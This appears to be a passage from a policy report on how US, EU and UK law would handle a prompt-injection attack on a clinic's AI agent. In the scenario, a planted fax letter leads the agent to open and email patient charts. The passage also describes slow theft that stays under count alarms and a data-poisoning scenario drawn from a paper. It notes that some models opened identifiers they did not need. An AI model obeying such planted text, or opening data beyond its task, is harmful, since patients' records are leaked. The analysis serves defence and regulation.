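A practice that faced a penalty might still argue over the word "disclosure". In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out a $4.3 million penalty against M.D. Anderson, a Texas cancer centre, over a stolen laptop and two lost USB drives with unencrypted records. The court held that disclosure requires an affirmative act, so losing data to a thief doesn't count. The clinic agent's case is less clear, because the practice's own software addressed and sent the email, which looks like an affirmative act, but an outsider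 tricked it into doing so. HHS cites court decisions that affect enforcement as one reason for revising the Security Rule.

Even under that argument, the practice would have to tell its patients. HIPAA's Breach Notification Rule covers any "acquisition, access, use, or disclosure" of PHI that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit, and the thief has acquired the charts. The rule exempts records encrypted to a federal standard, but the thief receives readable text.

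### Who has to notice, and by when?

An impermissible use or disclosure counts as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the PHI was compromised. To show this, it must assess at least four factors: what the records contained, who received them, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed them, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk since. The outcome for the clinic agent depends mainly on who received the records.

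| Event | Recipient | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A planted letter makes the agent email charts to a stranger | Somebody with no duty to protect them | The practice must notify patients |
| The agent sends a referral to the wrong cardiology practice, which confirms that it deleted the email | An organisation that HIPAA also binds | Perhaps no notice, if the practice documents a low probability of compromise |
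| A planted letter makes the agent open 300 charts, but the email tool refuses the address | Nobody outside the practice and its contractors | Probably no notice, but the practice still has to assess the event |

The last row is the least settled case. Opening the charts served no permitted purpose, so it was arguably an impermissible use even though no data got out. In Lee, Banerjee and Lee's trials, some models opened identifiers they didn't need, even without an attack. A practice that checks only what its agent sends would never assess such events.

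After a breach, the practice must notify the affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 calendar days of discovery. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the practice must also notify HHS in the same period. If it affects more than 500 residents of one state, the practice must also tell the news media there. If fewer than 500 people are affected, the practice has until 60 days after the end of the calendar year to tell HHS. If it discovered the theft of 300 charts in early January, HHS might not hear of it for almost 14 months.

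After discovering a breach, a subcontractor such as the model company has up to 60 days to tell the vendor, the vendor has up to 60 days to tell the practice, and the practice has up to 60 days to tell patients. If the model company noticed first and everyone used all the time available, patients would learn of the theft 180 days later. These limits don't excuse unreasonable delay, and the contracts can set much shorter deadlines. The practice's 60 days may also start when the vendor discovers the breach, if the vendor is legally the practice's representative rather than an independent contractor.

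A breach counts as discovered once the organisation knows of it or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence, so a practice can't delay the deadline by never looking. But no regulator has explained what reasonable diligence means for an agent that opens charts all day, and the answer would depend heavily on what the logs could show.

### Would the logs show it?

HHS acknowledges that the Security Rule doesn't specify what data an organisation must log or how often it must review the logs. The organisation decides both, based on its risk analysis and technical capabilities. A separate provision requires regular review of system activity but sets no interval.

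Evidence of the fax attack would be in several places. The EHR's log would show that the agent's account opened 300 charts, and the mail server's log would show a message to an unfamiliar address. The fax service would hold the letter, and the vendor's servers might hold the text that the model read and the tool calls it wrote. Nobody could tell from any one of these that the letter caused the theft. The practice would need the vendor's records to connect them, and HIPAA doesn't require the vendor to keep a record of what its model read before each action.

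A simple alarm on the number of charts opened each day would catch the most obvious attacks. If the practice receives 100 letters a day and the agent normally opens one chart for each, a theft of 300 charts in one night would quadruple the day's total. An attacker who sent one letter a day and took ten charts each time would raise the total by only 10%, which might look like a busy day. At that rate, copying every chart in the practice would take more than three years, so even a simple alarm limits the loss.

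The alarm works only if the agent has its own account. The Security Rule requires a unique identifier for each user so that an organisation can track who did what. If an agent works under a receptionist's login, the organisation can't tell from the login which of them acted.

### Can privacy rules hide an attack?

Some researchers argue that privacy law makes attacks on medical AI harder to find. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026, Journal of Medical Internet Research) makes this argument most fully, but it covers data poisoning, the corruption of training data, rather than prompt injection.

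In one of Abtahi's hypothetical attacks, 200 to 500 people book real appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms. Ambient scribes record the visits accurately, and a health system later trains its diagnostic software on the records. The false visits make up less than 0.1% of the data, and the attack costs between $20,000 and $200,000. An analyst would have to compare visits across many patients to detect it. Abtahi argues that HIPAA and European privacy law discourage this comparison, because investigators must justify it with evidence that they can get only by making it.

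The paper rates its confidence in this scenario as low and gives no precedent for it. It also concedes that both legal systems permit data processing for operations and security, and calls the obstacles operational hurdles. It claims that most institutions avoid large-scale analysis of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules. This is plausible, but it reflects lawyers' caution more than what the law prohibits.

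For the clinic agent, the argument is weak within a single practice, because the practice may examine its own logs and letters for security and the Security Rule requires it to review them. The argument is stronger across practices. A vendor with 500 customers could search all their faxes for the same planted passage, but as a business associate it may use PHI only as its contracts allow. A vendor that didn't get this permission in advance would have to get it during an attack.

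Deleting data to protect privacy can also destroy evidence. A practice may prefer a model company that deletes every letter and answer at once, since that leaves less PHI to steal. After an attack, that company couldn't tell which letters had contained the planted text. Complete logs would preserve that evidence, but they amount to a second copy of the charts that could be stolen. One compromise is for the vendor to store the logs for a fixed period on a system that the agent can't reach.

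### What the model company owes

HIPAA requires a written contract between the practice and the vendor, and another between the vendor and the model company. The vendor and the model company are business associates, and each must agree to use PHI only as its contract permits, follow the Security Rule, report breaches and security incidents, and bind its own subcontractors to the same terms. Business associates are also directly liable to the Office for Civil Rights for many violations.

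The duty to report security incidents covers failed attempts, because the Security Rule's definition of an incident includes them. HHS gives the example of a ping, a routine signal that tests whether a computer is reachable. Even if a firewall blocks the ping, a business associate must still report it as the contract provides. A planted letter that the vendor's software defeated would seem to qualify more clearly than a ping. But contracts commonly cover failed attempts with a general notice, so the practice might never hear about that letter.

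The contract that HIPAA requires doesn't have to specify how well a model must resist planted instructions or who pays for a breach. The model company would also have a good defence, because it received text from the vendor and returned text to it, as the contract allowed. The vendor's software sent the email, for the practice. Unless the model company had promised more, most of the liability would fall on the vendor and the practice, even though the model's behaviour was one of the causes.

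Besides a fixed release and a long notice period, the vendor could ask the model company for attack test results on each release and prompt reports of newly discovered attacks. The practice could require the vendor to limit the agent to one chart per letter, keep logs of tool calls, report a suspected theft within a few days and pay for notifying patients. A small practice that signs a standard contract has little power to insist on these terms. A large hospital system has more, and a vendor that accepted its terms would probably build one product for all its customers, including small practices.

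None of these protections exists if a staff member connects an unapproved tool. Sending PHI to a company that has not signed a business associate contract generally violates HIPAA, even if nobody attacks the tool. Some of the organisations in Imprivata's survey that run AI without formal IT approval may already be doing this.

### Enforcement so far

No penalty for an attack on an AI agent appears to be public yet, and the recent cases concern older kinds of failure. In *OSF Healthcare pays $552,250 for HIPAA violations from ransomware breach*, Jaeger (2026) reported a payment in August over ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. The same month, the Office for Civil Rights settled with Azul Vision over a patient's right to obtain records. In the blog post *Record Access Remains an Issue*, health lawyer Fisher (2026) writes that the office's settlements have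 slowed significantly over the past year and a half.

States also enforce privacy law. In November, New York and other states settled with a company that had failed to protect medical data, as Ledda (2026) reports in *Company that failed to protect medical data agrees to $300,000 penalty*. Criminals had accessed files on 4.2 million New York residents, so the $300,000 penalty comes to about seven cents per resident. The company also had to improve its security, and a breach brings other costs, such as notification and lawsuits. Still, a vendor that compared only the penalty with the price of redesigning its agent might well leave the agent unchanged.

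Because there are no AI cases, a practice can't look up how the Office for Civil Rights judges a risk analysis that left out prompt injection. Investigations can take years and health care agents are new, so the lack of cases doesn't show that agents are exempt from the rules.

### The proposal to strengthen the Security Rule

HHS's proposal, published on 6 January 2025, would end the distinction between "required" safeguards and "addressable" ones, which an organisation may replace or omit if it documents why they aren't reasonable. Encryption is addressable now and would become mandatory, with limited exceptions. Organisations would also have to keep a written inventory of their technology, map how electronic PHI moves, review their documentation at least once a year and verify that business associates have put technical safeguards in place. A business associate that activated its emergency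 plan would have to tell its customers within 24 hours.

The proposed update to the HIPAA Security Rule would cover AI tools mainly through its inventory requirement. FBT Gibbons' *Proposed HIPAA Security Rule Requires AI Governance* reports that HHS would expect organisations to list AI software that creates, receives, stores or transmits electronic PHI, and to use the list in their risk analysis. According to JD Supra's *AI Meets HIPAA Security*, HHS also believes the rule protects electronic PHI in AI training data and in the algorithms that organisations develop or use.

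The law firm overstates HHS's proposal in its title. HHS discusses AI in a request for information, alongside quantum computing and virtual reality, rather than in its proposed amendments. The inventory would cover an AI agent because it covers software generally.

Parts of the proposal would help against the fax attack. A practice that had to list the clinic agent and map its data would find it harder to overlook the route from the fax line to the email tool. Having to verify the vendor's safeguards would give even a small practice a reason to ask for evidence. Mandatory encryption would not stop the agent, and the 24-hour notice would help only if the vendor noticed the theft and treated it as an emergency. The proposal would not specifically limit which charts an agent may open or where it may send them.

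The EHR Association, the trade body of EHR vendors, criticises the proposal in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) for relying on outside standards without naming them. For example, the proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow the recommendations of unspecified authorities. The association says it understands why HHS did this, and the approach does let a rule keep up with technology. The objection would be stronger for agents, because cryptographers largely agree on which methods are sound, but there is no comparable agreement on how well an agent should resist planted text.

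The proposal is a long way from taking effect. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that in July the government reclassified it as a "long-term action" and moved the expected date from May 2026 to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) takes the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finalise at least some of the proposal, but cautions that such dates can change. HHS proposed that a final rule take effect 60 days after publication and that organisations comply 180 days later. If HHS kept those periods and published in July 2027, organisations would have to comply from around March 2028, and some existing vendor contracts could stay unchanged until about September 2028. The current rule applies in the meantime, according to HHS's summary of the proposal, *HIPAA Security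 Rule NPRM*.

### Apps that patients choose for themselves

If a patient asks the practice to send her chart to an app she chose, HIPAA doesn't cover the app's copy, because the app's company doesn't work for the practice and so is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. An assistant on her phone that reads the chart, opens web pages and sends email could leak the chart in the same way as the clinic agent.

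HHS has just made such transfers easier. Its new Privacy Rule gives providers 15 days to answer a request for records and makes transfers to personal health apps free (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Paula Stannard, director of the Office for Civil Rights, is "convinced" that the rule will improve data sharing and the coordination of care (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). Two advocates of data sharing, Kristen Valdes and Lisa Bari, welcome the change and ask for records in a form that AI can use (Health Data Management, 2026, *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps*). The change helps patients take their history to a new doctor or have software explain it, but it also moves more charts out of HIPAA's protection and to AI companies.

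The Federal Trade Commission covers part of the gap. Its Health Breach Notification Rule applies to companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records, meaning electronic records that can draw on several sources and that the individual manages or controls. An app that imports charts from two hospitals fits this definition well. A general-purpose chatbot is less clearly covered, because a patient who pastes in one lab result may not have created a personal health record. If someone acquires data from a covered record without the patient's authorisation, the company must notify the patient within 60 days and must also notify the Commission. The rule sets no security standard, so for security the Commission relies on its general power against unfair and deceptive practices. It could use that power against a company that promised to keep records safe and then gave its agent unlimited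 access to email.

The Commission first enforced the notification rule in 2023, against the prescription discount company GoodRx, which had shared users' health data with advertisers. The Commission treated the company's own disclosure as a breach, though no hacker was involved. A leak should therefore not fall outside the rule merely because an agent, following a planted instruction, sent the records using the app's own tools.

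Some state laws add protection. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health data that HIPAA doesn't, requires consent for many uses, requires reasonable security and lets consumers sue. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. A Washington patient could therefore have a clearer route to court if her own app leaked her chart than she would have under HIPAA if her clinic's agent leaked it.

### What EHR certification asks of a connected agent

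The EHR could be used to screen agents, since most need to go through it to read a chart. The federal certification programme tests the EHR for security functions such as authentication, access control and audit logs, and for a standard interface through which outside apps can request data, but it doesn't test the apps themselves. Under the rules in force when HHS last proposed to change them, an EHR company could verify that an app's developer was genuine before registering the app, but it didn't have to examine how well the app resists attacks.

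Federal law prohibits information blocking, meaning practices that unreasonably interfere with access to electronic health information. An EHR company that refused every AI agent would risk violating this law. An exception allows security measures that address a specific risk and treat similar apps alike. Under this exception, the company could probably limit every agent that reads outside documents to one chart at a time. It would have a harder time defending a refusal that applied only to its competitors' agents.

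Without the prohibition, EHR companies, which sell their own agents, could cite security as a reason to refuse any rival that asked to connect. But the prohibition also leaves nobody in the certification programme responsible for checking whether a connected agent can be tricked.

The programme is more likely to shrink than to take on that job. HHS proposed changes to it on 29 December 2025, and Inside Privacy's *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda Signaling Upcoming Health Privacy and Interoperability Updates* lists them among the department's planned rules for 2026. According to *HHS regulatory agenda sets 2026 timeline for HIPAA updates*, a post by the email security vendor Paubox, the planned final rule would trim certification requirements and has a target date of August 2026. Under the proposal, "access" in the information-blocking rules includes access by automated means, such as autonomous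 AI systems. An EHR company then could not refuse the clinic agent access simply because it is an agent, and would have to identify a particular risk, such as a login that opens 12,000 charts.

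## How do the rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom differ?

If the vendor also sold the clinic agent to practices in Ireland and England, the planted fax would work the same way there, but different laws would apply. More agents count as medical devices in the European Union than in the United States, and newer EU software laws cover some of the agents that don't count as devices. Great Britain still uses older device rules, so the National Health Service (NHS) does much of the checking when it buys software.

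### More agents count as devices in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021. As in US law, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so software that only books appointments or stores and forwards records is not a device. But the MDR has no equivalent of the US exclusion for advice that a clinician can independently review. An agent that offers a clinician several blood pressure drugs with the evidence for each is a device in the EU but probably not in the US.

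The MDR has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Under its Rule 11, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Makers of class I software generally assess their own products. For class IIa and above, a notified body must assess the maker before the product goes on sale. Notified bodies are organisations that EU governments have authorised to check devices.

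| Version of the clinic agent | In the US | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling only | Not a device | Not a device |
| Chart summary for clinicians | Probably not a device | A device if the summary interprets the record for diagnosis or treatment |
| Treatment suggestion, several options with reasons | Probably not a device | Device, class IIa or higher |
| Treatment suggestion, one of several reasonable options | Device | Device, class IIa or higher |
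| Autonomous renewal | Almost certainly a device | Almost certainly a device, class IIa or higher |

A dose too high for failing kidneys could put a patient in hospital, so the vendor would struggle to justify classifying the treatment versions below class IIb.

### What the device regulation requires

The MDR puts its cybersecurity duties in Annex I, among the general requirements for safety and performance, rather than in a separate section like Section 524B. Clause 17.2 requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, with risk management that includes information security. Clause 17.4 requires them to specify the security measures the software needs, including protection against unauthorised access. I3CGLOBAL's *EU MDR Cybersecurity Requirements for Medical Device Software and MDCG Guidance* explains that Clause 23.4 covers the security information users must receive.

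"Unauthorised access" describes the fax attack poorly, because the agent opens the charts under its own account. The phrase "state of the art" is more useful because its meaning changes as the field does. Limits on which charts an agent can open and which recipients it can send them to are now well known and inexpensive, so a notified body could reasonably ask why one letter can still cause an agent to open 12,000 charts.

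National regulators explained these clauses in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2019-16 rev. 1* (2020). According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-16* (2026), manufacturers should design and test suitable controls, describe the secure environment their device needs, and monitor vulnerabilities after release. Brennan (2020), in *New Guidance Targets Device Cybersecurity Under MDR, IVDR*, adds that manufacturers should foresee how someone might exploit a weakness. The guidance is older than AI agents, but a vendor could hardly claim that it couldn't foresee a planted letter now that security agencies have warned about prompt injection.

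The MDR doesn't mention threat models or SBOMs. However, notified bodies increasingly ask for both, along with penetration tests, according to Blue Goat Cyber's *EU MDR & IVDR cybersecurity guide*. The company sells security services to device makers, so it has a commercial interest in making this claim.

Like the FDA's rules, the MDR doesn't require manufacturers to report the theft of records alone. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner after a death or a serious threat to public health. But an incident is serious only if it harms, or could harm, someone's health, so the theft of 300 charts wouldn't qualify.

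### The AI Act's list of attacks

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, protects fundamental rights as well as health. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that these include AI systems that are themselves medical devices. This applies only if a notified body has to assess the device, so a treatment version in class IIa would be high-risk but a self-assessed class I product generally wouldn't.

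Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. This fits the fax attack well, since the letter's sender changes what the agent does. The article also lists attacks specific to AI that developers must address where appropriate:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which corrupts ready-made parts used in training
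- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- attacks that exploit flaws in the model

Prompt injection isn't on the list by name, but a planted letter is an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake. The FDA's draft guidance includes a similar list, which would not be binding even if the agency finalised it.

Other duties in the AI Act would also help. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs and be designed so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of automation bias. The vendor and the model company must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply, and HIPAA doesn't require contracts to include such a term. The vendor must also assess risks to fundamental rights, which include data protection under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For medical devices, the Act requires incident reports only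 for violations of laws that protect these rights. The theft of a patient's chart could therefore be reportable under the AI Act even though it isn't under the MDR.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July 2026 amendment, gives two new dates. Stand-alone systems in sensitive fields, such as employment or access to essential services, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products covered by Annex I, section A, of the Act, which include medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, written before the final vote, gives the same date for devices and shows that the original one was August 2027. An agent that sorts emergency patients by urgency could have to comply from December 2027, because the Act lists emergency triage among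 the sensitive uses.

The Commission wanted to move medical devices to section B, where most of the Act would no longer apply to them directly. Gleiss Lutz, a law firm, reports that the Council and Parliament rejected the move in May. MedTech Europe, a trade body, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI got an exemption and medical technology did not. It wanted a single set of requirements in device law, which would spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of paperwork.

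Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) cites the lack of technical standards as a key reason for the delay. Article 15 does not set a minimum level of resistance to attack, so vendors will depend on those standards to know how much testing is enough.

A transition rule could weaken the effect further. Cuatrecasas explains that a vendor that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. If replacing the language model counts as a significant change, a vendor would have a reason to keep an old model that is easier to mislead.

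### The revision of the device regulation

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed amending the MDR. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, shows that national governments had almost finished a first read-through but had not agreed a common position. The European Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027, after which the Parliament and the Council would have to negotiate a shared text.

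The proposal would name cybersecurity in Annex I and subject device makers to reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. It would also exempt devices from most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. In June, several governments still supported limiting the AI Act, although the Council and Parliament had rejected the move to section B a month earlier. Some wanted stronger powers to set AI requirements within device law. It was also undecided how much cybersecurity law to copy into device law.

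Changes to how software is classified may matter more to the clinic agent. Mondaq's *From complexity to clarity* reports that the new wording is meant to put more software in class I, though it is unclear how much would move. A class I agent wouldn't need assessment by a notified body and, under the current AI Act, usually wouldn't be high-risk. The revision could therefore add security requirements to the MDR while removing the outside check on whether some agents meet them.

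### Agents that are not devices

The scheduling version of the clinic agent can open the same 12,000 charts. No US product security law applies to its vendor. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act generally covers software and connected products, but it excludes medical devices regulated under the MDR.

From 11 December 2027, makers of these products must assess security risks, supply security updates and compile an SBOM. The list doesn't have to go beyond top-level components, so it could leave out the faulty mail connector in the earlier example, which is inside the agent framework.

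Products must also go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical operating conditions, so this rule does not necessarily exclude every agent that reads outside mail, even though nobody can rule out prompt injection. A vendor that limited its agent to one chart per letter and a fixed list of recipients could argue that the mass theft was no longer practical. Without those limits, its case would be much weaker.

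The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. When a maker learns that an attacker is actively exploiting a vulnerability, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility", which is broad enough to cover a model's tendency to follow planted text. A researcher's letter that worked only on invented patients wouldn't trigger the duty, because no attacker had used it.

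The Act might not cover the clinic agent at all. It covers products and any remote processing by the maker that they need to work. If the vendor supplies a program that practices install, such as a connector to the EHR, the Act covers that program and the vendor's servers it relies on. A service that staff use only through a browser is probably outside the Act. The vendors of two agents with the same permissions could therefore have different duties if only one of them supplies a program to install.

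The European Health Data Space regulation applies to EHR systems, which it defines broadly as software that stores, imports, edits or displays certain types of health data for use in care. The clinic agent edits medication lists, so it might count as one. From March 2029, systems that handle patient summaries and prescriptions must include a standard logging component that records who opened which type of data and when. The requirement extends to systems that handle test results and discharge reports in March 2031. Such a log would show that the agent's account had opened 300 charts, but it wouldn't contain the letter that caused the agent to open them.

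The NIS2 directive regulates organisations rather than products. It generally covers health care providers with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in both turnover and assets, which includes most hospitals but few practices with 12,000 patients. These providers must manage security risks from their suppliers, including an agent's vendor. After a significant incident, they must give an early warning within 24 hours, a notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. NIS2 takes effect through national laws, and many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them.

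### Stolen records under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the theft of patient charts no matter what kind of product the agent is. Like HIPAA, it requires security appropriate to the risk, taking cost into account, and contracts between the practice, the vendor and the model company. It also requires organisations to test their safeguards regularly.

Some GDPR duties go further than HIPAA's. Organisations may process only the personal data they need for a purpose, with no exception for treatment. This limits both how many charts the agent may open and how much of a chart it may send to the rehabilitation centre. A personal data breach includes unauthorised access and alteration as well as disclosure. If a planted letter made the agent write a false dose into a patient's record, that would arguably be a breach even if no data left the practice.

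The practice must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must tell patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high. The Irish regulator should hear of a theft of 300 charts within three days, while the US health department might not hear of one for almost 14 months. The vendor must also alert the practice without undue delay, but it has no fixed deadline, so a slow vendor can still hold up the notice.

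Patients can sue for compensation under the GDPR but not under HIPAA. In a 2023 case over a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that fear of future misuse of data can count as damage. It also held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its measures were appropriate. A medical practice whose agent could email any chart to any address would find that hard to prove.

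In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the breach notice rule by extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the regulator only for high-risk breaches. Theft of patient charts would probably still require notice, but sending a referral to the wrong specialist might not.

### Great Britain's older device rules

The MDR began to apply after the UK had left the EU, so Great Britain kept rules based on the directives that the MDR replaced. These rules require manufacturers to validate their software and manage its risks but do not mention information security. Northern Ireland follows the MDR, and Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark.

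The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. In Great Britain, many makers of AI software declare their own products to be class I. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, an independent commission set up by the MHRA found that this leaves a limited understanding of the products' risks and benefits. The commission thought some of these products might need more scrutiny than self-registration before deployment.

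The MHRA has also clarified which AI note-taking tools aren't devices. HTN reports that these include tools intended only to transcribe or summarise clinical conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. The summary version of the clinic agent resembles these tools. The agency assumes that a clinician sees the output, but no clinician sees the clinic agent's referral emails.

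The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It proposed staged authorisation, which the government's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), compares to learner drivers' L-plates. New models would work under close supervision before the MHRA gave them fuller authorisation, and monitoring would continue while the product was in use. The commission also recommended stronger enforcement powers. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The existing device rules apply until new ones replace them.

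For agents, the commission proposed oversight that would "mirror" the assessment of health professionals. Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*, summarising a report in the Health Service Journal, explains that agents would have to show their ability over time before taking on more complex work. This is a sensible way to test clinical skill but a weaker test of security, because a year of handling ordinary letters gives little information about how an agent will respond to one written to manipulate it. Unlike a trainee doctor's judgment, an agent's can also change overnight if the supplier replaces the underlying model.

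### What the NHS checks before it buys

In England, buyers are supposed to examine software that device law leaves out. NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* sets out five areas for them to check: clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability and accessibility. The manufacturer completes a standard form for each version of its product, and the buyer assesses the answers. The criteria cover software that helps staff manage their time, so they would apply to the scheduling version of the clinic agent. They also cover free trials and tools that NHS organisations build themselves.

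The criteria are a condition of purchase. NHS England's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* describes them as "not legally required" but essential. A small practice may have nobody qualified to question the vendor's answers on technical security. On 6 April 2026, NHS England replaced the form with one a quarter shorter, so that suppliers do not have to submit the same evidence twice.

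Suppliers with access to patient data must also complete the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, a separate security self-assessment. Healthcare Management's *NHS England adopts Cyber Assessment Framework* reports that NHS England is moving the toolkit to the national Cyber Assessment Framework.

General-purpose software falls outside the DTAC, so an office assistant that a receptionist connects to the practice's mailbox wouldn't need the form, even if the mailbox received patients' letters. The NHS's shared email service has its own rules for one such product, Microsoft Copilot. The *Copilot Extensibility Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires agents that staff build with Copilot tools to meet the service's security and data standards.

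### British warnings about agents

The clearest British statements about agents come from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In May 2026, it and agencies from other countries jointly issued the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which explains that agents inherit the weaknesses of their language models, including prompt injection. ASIS International's *Agentic AI safety guidance* reports that the agencies strongly recommended restricting agents' access to sensitive data.

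On 20 August the NCSC published interim advice after several incidents in which AI models had acted without permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the main recommendations are that organisations first assess how much autonomy a system needs, then work out what could go wrong, isolate the agent and control its access tightly. Formal guidance is still to come. For the clinic agent, the interim advice leads to the same design as FDA's principle of least privilege, but neither the vendor nor the practice has to follow the advice.

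The UK government's voluntary code of practice on AI security, published in January 2025, names indirect prompt injection as a risk that distinguishes AI from other software. No US or EU law names this risk.

Armitage (2025), a general practitioner, raises the same concern in *Prompt injection attacks*, an article for colleagues. Armitage uses the EchoLeak flaw to argue that one successful attack on an agent could expose a practice's entire database. In Britain, these records include mental health notes and safeguarding information, such as concerns that a child is at risk. Armitage gives no case of such a theft, and the argument depends on the agent having access to every patient's record.

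If a theft happened, the UK's version of the GDPR would apply. It sets the same 72-hour limit for notifying the Information Commissioner's Office. Breaches of medical data almost always require this notice, according to *Cyber security for healthcare*, a guide by the IT supplier Connection Technologies.

Software suppliers face penalties too. In March 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office fined Advanced Computer Software Group, an NHS supplier, £3.07 million over security failures that preceded a 2022 ransomware attack. Hackers took the personal information of 79,404 people, so the fine was about £39 per person, compared with about seven cents per New York resident in the November settlement. One case from each country can't show how the two systems compare overall, but a fine that size would cost far more than adding a recipient list.

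### The three systems compared

| Question | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone review security before sale? | FDA does, if the agent is a device that needs a filing | A notified body does for devices in class IIa or higher. Makers of most other products assess themselves. | An approved body does for higher-class devices, but many AI makers self-declare. NHS buyers in England check health software as a matter of policy. |
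| Does the law require an SBOM? | Yes, for cyber devices that need a filing | Not for devices, though notified bodies may ask. From December 2027, yes for other products under the Cyber Resilience Act. | No |
| Does the law name AI-specific attacks? | No. FDA's draft guidance lists some. | Yes, in the AI Act, which applies to devices from August 2028. It doesn't name prompt injection. | No. A voluntary code names indirect prompt injection. |
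| Does the loss of records count as a harm? | Not under device rules, but HIPAA covers it | Not under the MDR, but the GDPR covers it and the AI Act arguably will | Not under device rules, but the UK GDPR covers it |
| How fast must someone report? | Device flaw: often no report if the vendor warns customers in 30 days and fixes the flaw in 60. Data breach: up to 60 days to tell patients. | Serious device incident: 15 days. Exploited flaw in another product: 24 hours. Data breach: 72 hours. | Serious device incident: 15 days. Data breach: 72 hours. |

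## Which changes to the rules have been proposed?

The main US proposal on generative AI in medicine is a discussion paper that FDA published on 18 August 2026. It covers only software that counts as a medical device, so it would leave out the scheduling version of the clinic agent. HHS, hospital buyers and industry groups could cover that version in other ways, such as through EHR certification, contracts and voluntary standards.

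### FDA's two scales for risk

Reviewers have traditionally judged software from tests on a representative sample of inputs. FDA warns that for generative AI "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for this approach, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). In its paper, FDA asks the public 26 questions about how to judge the risk of these products, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

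To judge risk, FDA suggests two scales. The first measures how independently the software acts. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a device regulation specialist's commentary, gives its four levels:

- **Non-directive:** the software provides information, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease.
- **Action-directing:** it tells somebody what to do, such as seek emergency care.
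- **Action-taking with supervision:** it acts while a health professional oversees it.
- **Fully autonomous:** it acts alone.

The second scale measures how badly a patient could be hurt if somebody relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe harm. Lenz compares the two scales to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The less supervision a product has, the more likely a wrong output is to reach the patient uncorrected.

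According to *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hall Render, FDA notes that advice becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it never uses the word "should". A vendor therefore can't lower its score with careful wording, and adding "talk to your doctor" may not lower it either.

The scales are still far from becoming a rule. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA doesn't explain which functions are devices, how much testing each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of device. The vendor of the clinic agent could therefore place its product on the grid without learning what requirements it would have to meet.

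### What the paper covers on agents and security

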